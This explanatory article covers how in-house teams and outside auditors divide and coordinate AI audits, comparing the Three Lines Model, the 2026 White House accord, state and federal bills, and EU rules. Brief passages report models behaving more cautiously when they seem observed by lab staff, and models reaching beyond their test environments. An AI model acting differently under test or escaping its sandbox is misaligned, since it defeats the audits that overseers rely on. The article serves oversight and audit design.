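# Internal and third-party AI audits: how in-house teams and outside auditors divide the work and coordinate

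## What internal and external AI audits are, and why organisations use both

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria, with a reported conclusion. An organisation can assign the audit to its own staff, to an independent outside body, or to both. The reason to use both is a trade-off between access and credibility. Staff know the system and can access nearly everything, but outsiders have limited reason to trust their findings because the company pays them. An outside auditor is more credible but usually has much less access.

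An audit requires criteria, the written requirements against which the auditor judges what it finds. Financial auditors have settled criteria. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gives the example of a firm such as KPMG, which checks a company's financial statement against a recognised accounting standard. For an AI system, the criteria might come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own safety policy. The auditor then provides assurance, meaning justified confidence that a claim is true, given by someone who has examined the evidence.

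In a hypothetical case, a developer will release a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, in ten weeks. Its in-house team has already tested the agent and has 5,000 graded transcripts of its behaviour. The developer has also hired an outside auditor, who has eight weeks to report. The auditor wants to know how far it can rely on transcripts it did not produce, and the in-house team may wonder why anyone needs to repeat its work. A customer who plans to use the agent on their own code has to decide whom to believe.

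### First, second and third parties

Auditors usually sort audits by who carries them out and for whom. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes three types in *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained* (2026). In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself for its own purposes. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, typically to check whether it is keeping to the contract. In a third-party audit, an independent body with no direct relationship to the customer or the supplier carries out the examination.

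*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives AI examples of first-, second- and third-party audits. A company's own AI ethics team can do first-party audits. A public agency that buys an AI product may want a second-party audit to test the product for bias. The US Food and Drug Administration acts as a third-party auditor when it audits a medical AI tool before it goes on sale.

Consultants are hard to classify under this scheme. ANSI counts consultants who act on a company's behalf as first-party auditors, but Raji and colleagues note that other people would call them a third party. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, is also hard to classify. Schuett treats it as an external auditor because it is not part of the companies whose models it tests. He adds that METR does not see itself as an auditor, and that it would count as internal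 under a rival definition based on whether the tester has a contract with the company.

Raji and colleagues suggest judging an audit by how it is arranged rather than by its label. If the audited company picks the auditor, pays it and decides what it may look at, and if little has to happen afterwards, the result may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party audit. That seems right, and it is why the definition of an external auditor should require an outside body to be independent of the audited organisation and reach its own conclusion.

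"Internal audit" is sometimes used loosely for any audit that a company's own staff do. In corporate governance, as Schuett explains, it means a specific team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors. The narrower meaning is more useful for AI, because a developer can employ many people to test its models and still have nobody who answers to the board for the quality of the testing. Other testing and auditing by a company's staff is more safely called "in-house".

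### Evaluations, red-teaming and certificates

Several things that people call audits are only parts or results of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the general term for these activities, including audits themselves. In the paper's terms, evaluation measures some property of a system or organisation. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines records, technologies and claims to give assurance about them.

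So the 5,000 transcripts in the invented example are evaluation results, which might show how often the agent ran a destructive command. An auditor also has to ask questions that cannot be answered from these results: whether that rate is acceptable under a given criterion, whether the graders scored the transcripts correctly, whether the tested version is the one going on sale, and whether anyone at the company would hold the release if the number were bad.

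Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) calls it adversarial testing and includes it as one test within one stage of a longer audit. Testers imagine what a hostile actor might try and write inputs meant to provoke rare but severe failures. Because they choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, the number of failures they find is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter one. If they find none, it may only be because they didn't think of the right inputs.

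If a third-party auditor finds that an organisation meets a standard, a certification body can issue a certificate. ISO, the international standards body, sets the requirements for certification audits in a separate standard, and the draft revision of its general auditing guideline concentrates on first- and second-party audits (ISO, 2025). For AI, developers can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001. This standard covers AI management systems, meaning how an organisation runs its AI work, so a certified developer could still release a harmful product, such as an agent that deletes customers' files.

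### The Three Lines Model

Most large companies deciding who should check whom start from the Three Lines Model, which comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The IIA published it in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense", dropped "Defense" from the name in 2020, and replaced the text again on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the latest revision keeps the core structure.

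The builders are the first line. They are responsible for the risks of what they make, and they design and run the controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or correct problems. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) puts research leads and product managers in this line. At the invented developer, the engineers who build the coding agent also build the feature that makes it ask before deleting a file.

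The model-governance team is the second line. Its in-house staff set rules for AI systems and monitor them, but do not build them. Marks's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* quotes the IIA's 2026 wording, which assigns such roles "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". In the invented example, the developer's model-governance team designs a release check (a set of tests that every version must pass before it ships) and monitors the results.

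Internal audit is the third line. It reports to the board and checks both other groups. For the coding agent, it would verify that the engineers ran the release check on the final version and assess whether that check is a good one. External auditors are outside all three lines. The IIA says they add assurance, either because regulators expect it or because the board or management wants more than the company's own people can give.

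Suppose the board asks the model-governance team whether its release check works. The team's answer is useful because nobody knows the check better, but it isn't independent assurance, for two reasons. The more obvious one is that the team has a conflict of interest. If it reports a flaw in the check, it is reporting its own mistake a few weeks before a launch. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a release can go out on time.

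The other reason is that even an honest team can overlook the same risk twice. If it never occurred to the team that the agent might copy passwords into a public code repository, the release check won't test for it, and the team's review of that check will probably miss it too. Asking the same people to be more careful doesn't help much. In *The Catalyst for Strong AI Governance* (2025), George Barham, a standards director at the IIA, recommends separating roles one step earlier, so that the people who design and develop an AI program are not the ones who test and deploy it.

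Reporting to the board would not make the model-governance team fully independent by the IIA's standard. The IIA allows such reporting lines, and the law requires them at some banks, but the 2020 version of the IIA's model (updated in 2024) describes roles of this kind as "never fully independent from management" because they take part in management's decisions. The IIA applies the same test to internal audit, which must decline to give assurance on any activity it runs or has recently run. For example, if the head of internal audit has taken charge of compliance, the board needs a qualified third party to check compliance. By the same logic, an outside firm that had designed the release check would be no better placed to vouch for it.

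In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, which Schuett cites, 88% said their organisations had adopted the model. But he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and in 2022 he saw no public sign that big technology companies or AI labs had adopted it. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone rather than the whole model. In a survey covering 37 multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though their perceptions may not match the actual change in risk.

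Marks, who writes on governance and risk, complains that the 2026 definition is now so broad that information security and finance fall in two lines at once, and he doubts that the model would change any decision a board makes. His first complaint has some merit at an AI developer, where the people who attack an AI system in testing may also help write its safeguards. His second is probably too harsh, because the model at least gives a board reason to ask whether the person who says a control works also built it.

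### What each side lacks

The strongest argument for in-house checking is timing. Raji, Smart and colleagues point out that outside audits have tended to come after release, when a faulty system has already harmed people. Outside auditors have also usually worked through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They could therefore see the model's outputs but not its training data or earlier versions, which companies often protect as trade secrets. Staff can examine all of this while the company can still change or drop the product.

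But the same authors admit that staff share an interest with the people they are checking. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu and colleagues, recounts that Google dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. The paper also describes how insiders' priorities affect what they think to look for. A company that makes policing software naturally attends to the police, who buy it, but the people being policed may want something quite different. An internal audit function that reports directly to the board has more protection than an ordinary team, though Schuett warns that senior management can capture it too.

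Outside auditors have roughly the opposite problem, which is limited access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) reported that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, had only the access that ordinary users have. They can still be useful because they don't share the developer's assumptions, and someone who has worked with several developers may notice that one lacks a safeguard the others have. British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, so outside checks don't always come too late.

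A newer problem particularly affects in-house testers. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko describes the experiment in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). The team kept the tasks the same and varied the identity it presented to the model. Answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. If a developer's tests reveal who is running them, the model may therefore behave slightly better in testing than it will with customers. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

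In the invented example, the in-house team knows which of the 5,000 transcripts came from an early build and how the graders handled borderline cases. An outside auditor could spend several of its eight weeks finding that out. The customer can check none of it and needs to hear from someone with no stake in the launch. The in-house team and the auditor can each provide what the other lacks, but only if they talk to each other and the auditor still reaches its own conclusions. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) makes a similar point about internal audit, that independence from management "does not mean complete isolation". Few organisations coordinate their checks well. In a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals that the IIA cites, 60% of organisations had not started to join up their various checks or were at an early stage, and 9% had a mature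 arrangement.

### From outside bias audits to a proposed audit system

The best-known early AI audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), was external. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products that classify faces by gender and found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had been testing face recognition products regularly for years. But according to Raji, Xu and colleagues, it had not measured differences between demographic groups, and so had missed that some products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. After *Gender Shades*, companies had a reason to find such faults before anyone else did. In 2020, Raji, Smart and colleagues, including Gebru and mostly at Google, published a framework for in-house audits that run alongside development,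 from initial scoping to final review.

*Outsider Oversight*, published two years later with the same lead author, Deborah Raji, argued that policy had come to depend too heavily on companies auditing themselves. She and her three co-authors compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, including organic food labels and nursing home inspections. Every scheme gave auditors some access to confidential information, which outsiders studying AI mostly lacked. Raji and her co-authors proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents and an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the body that supervises the auditors of US public companies. They also saw significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or a central fund pay for the work.

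Little of that existed by the end of 2025. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that outside assurance at frontier developers rarely went beyond security certificates and tests of particular capabilities and safeguards, with little sign of checks on how the companies govern themselves. Brundage and colleagues judged that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, but that the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance included work such as METR's review of a report by Anthropic, a frontier developer, on the risk of sabotage by its models.

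In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its staff. A voluntary White House accord the same month added to the pressure on large developers to bring in outside auditors. But Krywko reported that month that there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

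## What laws and voluntary commitments ask of each side

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire one, and Illinois will require the biggest developers to do so from 2028. The European Union already requires yearly outside audits of large online platforms, but not of AI developers.

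These regimes differ most in what outsiders must judge. Under some, outsiders test the model itself. Under others, they check whether the company's controls work, whether it follows its own safety policy, or whether that policy is good enough. A developer can pass one of these checks and fail another. In the invented example, an auditor might confirm that the engineers ran every test in the release check, as company policy requires, even though none would reveal that the agent copies passwords into public code.

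### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is two pages long and states that companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits.

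The first layer is internal controls. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, these should monitor models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

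For the second layer, each company should "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that any problems are fixed. For the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

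This looks a lot like the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added, but either a model-governance team or internal audit could fill the second layer. If the team that fills it also has to get problems fixed, it will sometimes be checking its own repairs, which the IIA would not count as independent assurance. A company that wants both functions would have to create a separate internal audit team, which the accord's wording allows but does not clearly require.

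The external auditor's task is also narrower than it may sound. The auditor has to find out whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If the invented developer had signed the accord, its auditor would need to find out whether the developer's own testing catches what it is supposed to catch, but would not necessarily have to test the coding agent. The auditor would then assess the 5,000 transcripts themselves as much as use them as evidence.

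The accord has no rule for how the internal team and the external auditor divide the work, even though both have the same question to answer. Their findings come together only at the board committee, which receives reports from both and can notice when they disagree. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they could still settle on a division of labour.

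The September text contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The agreement sets no date for an auditor to finish an audit.

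Under these deadlines, an auditor hired in December may start a month before the company has minimum standards for the controls under audit. The auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but it would not yet have settled criteria for judging the controls.

The December announcement also describes the auditor's job differently from the September text. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The September text assigns monitoring to the first layer and has the auditor check whether that monitoring works. A company that followed the looser December wording could hire an outside firm to run some tests on a model without examining the company's controls.

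The accord sets no particular consequence for a breach. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord also does not define independence, and a technology auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that it needs rules for auditors. The text leaves room for turning the commitments into law later.

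### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

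SB 53 requires developers only to disclose their use of outside checks. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report it publishes with each new frontier model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved very few could comply by saying so. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

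Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like California's law, the amended act does not require outside audits. The two differ mostly in supervision. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Fines under the New York act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

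Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that it covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including Anthropic and OpenAI. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the audit requirement.

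The Illinois law gives in-house teams time to prepare before outside audits begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that whistleblower protections and a disclosure duty begin on 1 January 2027, and that the safety framework and annual audit become compulsory a year later. This order seems sensible, since an auditor needs a framework and some records before it can judge compliance. But it also means the first compulsory audits of frontier developers in the United States are more than a year away.

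Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that the maximum penalties, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, match New York's. These sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more than the fine. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists confidential channels for staff to report safety problems among the act's provisions. These channels could also help auditors, because reports leave a record that auditors can ask about.

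### Bills before Congress

Three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The proposed laws differ on who should assess developers from outside. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would both rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies. The MONITOR Act would also create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

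The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed scheme on paper, at least in the version that members of both parties introduced in July. That version would create two kinds of outside check. The first is a yearly compliance audit for "large" frontier developers, those with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own published framework, and describe and explain any material deviation.

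A compliance audit checks a developer against its own promises, which gives the developer a reason to promise less or to promise vaguely. The July bill would limit this problem by having the regulator set minimum requirements for frameworks. It would also require "very large" developers, those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, to have a licensed verifier judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate.

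Adequate has a specific meaning in the bill: a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. In symbols, a verifier would be asking roughly whether

*expected benefit > expected catastrophic harm*

after safeguards. This is much harder to audit than compliance with a policy. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about the benefits of a model that nobody has used yet. A catastrophe, in the bill's definition, means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of model behaviour. An invented coding agent that deleted one customer's files would do real harm without coming anywhere near this threshold.

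The bill would also govern how the two sides interact. The compliance auditor would have to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority, so it could not just recheck the in-house team's results. A verifier would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time. The developer could dispute a finding but could not negotiate its removal before the regulator saw it.

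Verifiers would have a strong reason to be strict, because the regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The regulator would not have to do so if the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer then failed to make. This exception may encourage verifiers to recommend every fix they can think of, leaving the in-house team to work out which ones matter.

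According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer that broke the audit or verification rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Defying a suspension order could cost $10 million a day.

The July version went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would also have stopped states from imposing audit duties of this kind, and the summary from Representative Lori Trahan's office named the Illinois act among the laws it targeted. Trahan has since proposed a revised version. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision sets no binding federal safety standards and that, like the other two proposals, it would leave stronger state laws in force. Representative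 Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally signed on to the new bill.

### The European Union's AI rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, and for AI systems with high-risk uses. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons. The Act's text does not specify whether the evaluators should come from inside or outside the company.

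Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent external evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. A developer may skip external testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if the developer searched early for a suitable evaluator and could not find one. In the latter case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

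The code's rules for the in-house side draw on the same ideas as the Three Lines Model. Developers assign separate responsibilities for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, monitoring them and giving assurance about how the company manages them. A head of internal audit could take the assurance role, with external assurance "as appropriate". So the code normally requires outsiders to test the model, but largely lets the company decide whether they also examine its processes. Under the White House accord, outsiders examine the controls but have no clear duty to test the model. A developer bound by both would probably need both kinds of outside work, perhaps from two different firms.

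Several companies are bound by both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign the code, although it signed the American accord. A company that departs from the code does not automatically break the law, but it must show that it meets its duties under the Act in some other way. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

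The Act sometimes lets providers of high-risk systems choose between an in-house and an outside conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under "internal control", the provider examines its own quality management, technical documentation and development process, and declares that the system conforms. Otherwise, the provider uses a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. The notified body reviews the documentation and the quality management system, issues a certificate if it is satisfied, and returns for periodic audits.

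Providers can choose between internal control and a notified body only for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and only if they have followed recognised European standards in full. If they haven't, or if no such standards exist, they must use a notified body. For most other listed uses, including systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, the provider must use internal control. AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, follows the procedures for those products. The EU has postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

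The rules for notified bodies contain one of the few explicit instructions on when an outsider may use in-house tests. The notified body starts from the provider's documentation and can ask for more evidence or further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to run adequate tests itself. This is a sensible default for AI audits generally, because the outsider redoes only the work that is inadequate. But the rules give little guidance on how to tell good work from bad, which the auditor in the invented example needs to do with the 5,000 transcripts.

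### Audits of large online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU regime with the most audit experience. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor judges whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks from its recommendation algorithms. The auditor then issues a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion.

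It also has an unusually clear rule on coordination. Each platform must have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and reports to the management body. This function organises and supervises the company's side of the audit, so the auditor has one office to deal with. When the audit report contains recommendations, the platform has a month to adopt a written reply setting out what it will do about them. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any other steps it has taken. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Act.

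### Model risk in US banks

US bank regulators divided the work of checking models among different groups long before AI developers did. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. Under the guidance, people who neither built nor used a model should validate it. Internal auditors should assess whether the whole arrangement works, but should not duplicate the validators' work.

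The guidance let banks hire outsiders to validate models, but someone at the bank still had to be able to understand and evaluate the results. If nobody at an AI developer can follow an external auditor's methods, the company can't fix the problems the auditor finds or spot the auditor's mistakes. The guidance had no fixed penalties, but examiners could criticise a bank for weak practice and press it to improve.

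Regulators replaced the 2011 text in April 2026, and the new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The old division of roles is still a useful pattern for AI companies, but a bank that adopted the hypothetical coding agent could not use the new guidance as criteria for auditing it.

### What mandatory audits have produced

The most studied compulsory AI audit is required by New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose candidates must have had an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for each later one.

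The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group. When the tool selects or rejects candidates, the formula is

*impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group*

If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can keep using the tool.

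*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that few employers disclosed anything. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, searching much as a job applicant would, and found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this state "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse numbers had more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. If so, the published audits make hiring tools in general look better than they are.

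Later evidence suggests that some of the silence was non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. One likely reason is that applicants seldom know that a tool has screened them, particularly when the employer hasn't posted the notice. A regulator that relies on complaints about a hidden system will probably receive few, whatever the quality of the audits. Complaining was also difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department.

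The DSA avoids the worst of these problems. The Commission names the platforms that the audit duty covers, so a missing report is clearly a breach. The platforms published their first reports in late 2024, and some ran to hundreds of pages. The overall opinions are hard to compare because a single negative conclusion on one duty makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with one small failing can therefore receive the same opinion as a platform with twenty serious ones. Readers have to go through the conclusions on each duty to learn much.

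It is less clear whether the audits have changed what platforms do. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, but it had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. The audits can't have prompted that case, although they may have helped with later ones. The best-documented effect of the DSA's audit rules so far is that outsiders can read regular reports, which is more than New York City achieved.

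The regimes compare as follows. The row for the FRONTIER Act follows its July 2026 text.

| Regime and status | In-house side | Outside side | Coordination | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary, September 2026) | Runs controls; a team checks them | Auditor or evaluator assesses whether controls work | Board committee receives both sides' reports | No enforcement mechanism |
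| California SB 53 (in force) | Publishes and follows a safety framework; reports incidents | No required audit; developer discloses use of third parties | No rule | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | No required audit | No rule | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois act (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Much as in California | Yearly audit of compliance | Framework and audit duties start together | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
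| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Publishes and follows a framework that meets federal minimums | Yearly compliance audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Auditor assesses internal controls; verifier reports to regulator and developer at once | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Tests models; assigns responsibility for assurance | Independent evaluators test models, with two exceptions | External tests add to internal ones | Underlying AI Act duties carry fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
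| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Checks its own conformity in most cases | Notified body for some biometric systems | Notified body runs its own tests if the provider's are inadequate | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Digital Services Act (in force) | Independent compliance function; written reply to recommendations | Yearly audit of compliance | Compliance function supervises the company's side of the audit | Up to 6% of turnover |
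| US bank guidance of 2011 (replaced in 2026) | Independent validation; internal audit reviews the arrangement | Optional outside validators | Someone in-house must be able to evaluate outsiders' results | Criticism from bank examiners |
| New York City Local Law 144 (in force) | Employer decides whether the law applies; publishes a summary | Yearly bias audit | No rule on sharing the work | $500 to $1,500 per violation |

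## Deciding which work each side does

Companies that hire auditors under the White House accord must decide for themselves how those auditors will share the work with in-house teams. Splitting an audit by activity, with staff running the tests and outsiders reviewing the results, works poorly because staff won't think of every test, and some records are too secret or change too fast for an outsider to review.

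It works better to split the audit by claim, meaning a specific statement that somebody will rely on, such as "the agent asks before it deletes a file". The procedure has five steps:

1. List the claims that the board, customers or regulators will rely on.
2. For each claim, ask who has the access and skill to check it, who would be judging their own work, how fast the evidence goes stale, how secret it is, and who must be convinced.
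3. Give the claim to one owner: the builders, the model-governance team, internal audit, the external auditor or a joint team.
4. Decide whether a mistake would do enough harm to justify a second check by a different method.
5. Write down every claim that nobody will check, and show the list to both sides and to the board.

### Listing the claims

Gomez and colleagues describe a method from internal auditing that is more systematic than listing claims from memory, which mostly produces the risks people already worry about. The auditor starts with a harm, traces the ways it could happen, breaks each one into steps, and marks the points where a control should stop the chain. An auditor can then check each control separately. In their example, the harm is a catastrophic cyberattack by someone misusing a model, and the method gives five things to check: the tests of the model's hacking ability,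 the filters that block harmful outputs, the monitoring of users, the response to incidents, and the decision to release.

The hypothetical coding agent could expose a customer's passwords to theft. It reads a file that contains them, copies them into its code and publishes the code, and a thief finds them before anyone notices. The developer might have a filter that hides passwords from the agent, a rule that the agent must ask before publishing, a scanner that looks for leaked passwords, and a procedure for warning customers. Someone can test the claim that each of these safeguards works, unlike the general claim that the agent is safe.

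Gomez and colleagues sort checks into three levels. Model-level checks cover the model's own behaviour, system-level checks cover the technology and procedures around it, such as access controls and monitoring, and governance-level checks cover who makes decisions and whether they have the right information. Model-level checks give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost a lot, delay releases and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways to get past a model's safeguards. Evidence about governance lasts longer because governance changes slowly.

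A company that checks only one level can miss serious problems at another. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017. Equifax could have passed a governance audit that looked only at its documents. Similarly, a system-level audit can show that monitoring would catch a successful attack on a model's safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed.

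### Five questions about each claim

Asking who has the necessary access and skill usually narrows the choice most. Only the builders can rerun a large set of tests on every new version, and an outside security specialist may be the only person who knows how thieves look for leaked passwords. If one side has the access and the other has the skill, they need a joint team. Such joint work is feasible, though still rare. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR piloted the first embedded assessment of frontier AI in March 2026.

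People should not give the final verdict on their own work, but they can do much of the checking. Builders can run a test if someone else decides whether the test was good and reads the raw results. Dividing the work this way resolves many apparent conflicts between access and independence.

Evidence about a fast-changing system quickly becomes outdated. Major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, and developers may change the software around a model far more often. An outside auditor who visits once a year can't keep up with these changes, but can check how the company makes decisions, which changes slowly, and whether its automatic monitoring works.

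Fewer people should see evidence that is secret, but secrecy is rarely a good reason to leave a claim unchecked. A developer might let only its internal audit team examine how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. The external auditor would then have to state that it had not examined the protections itself.

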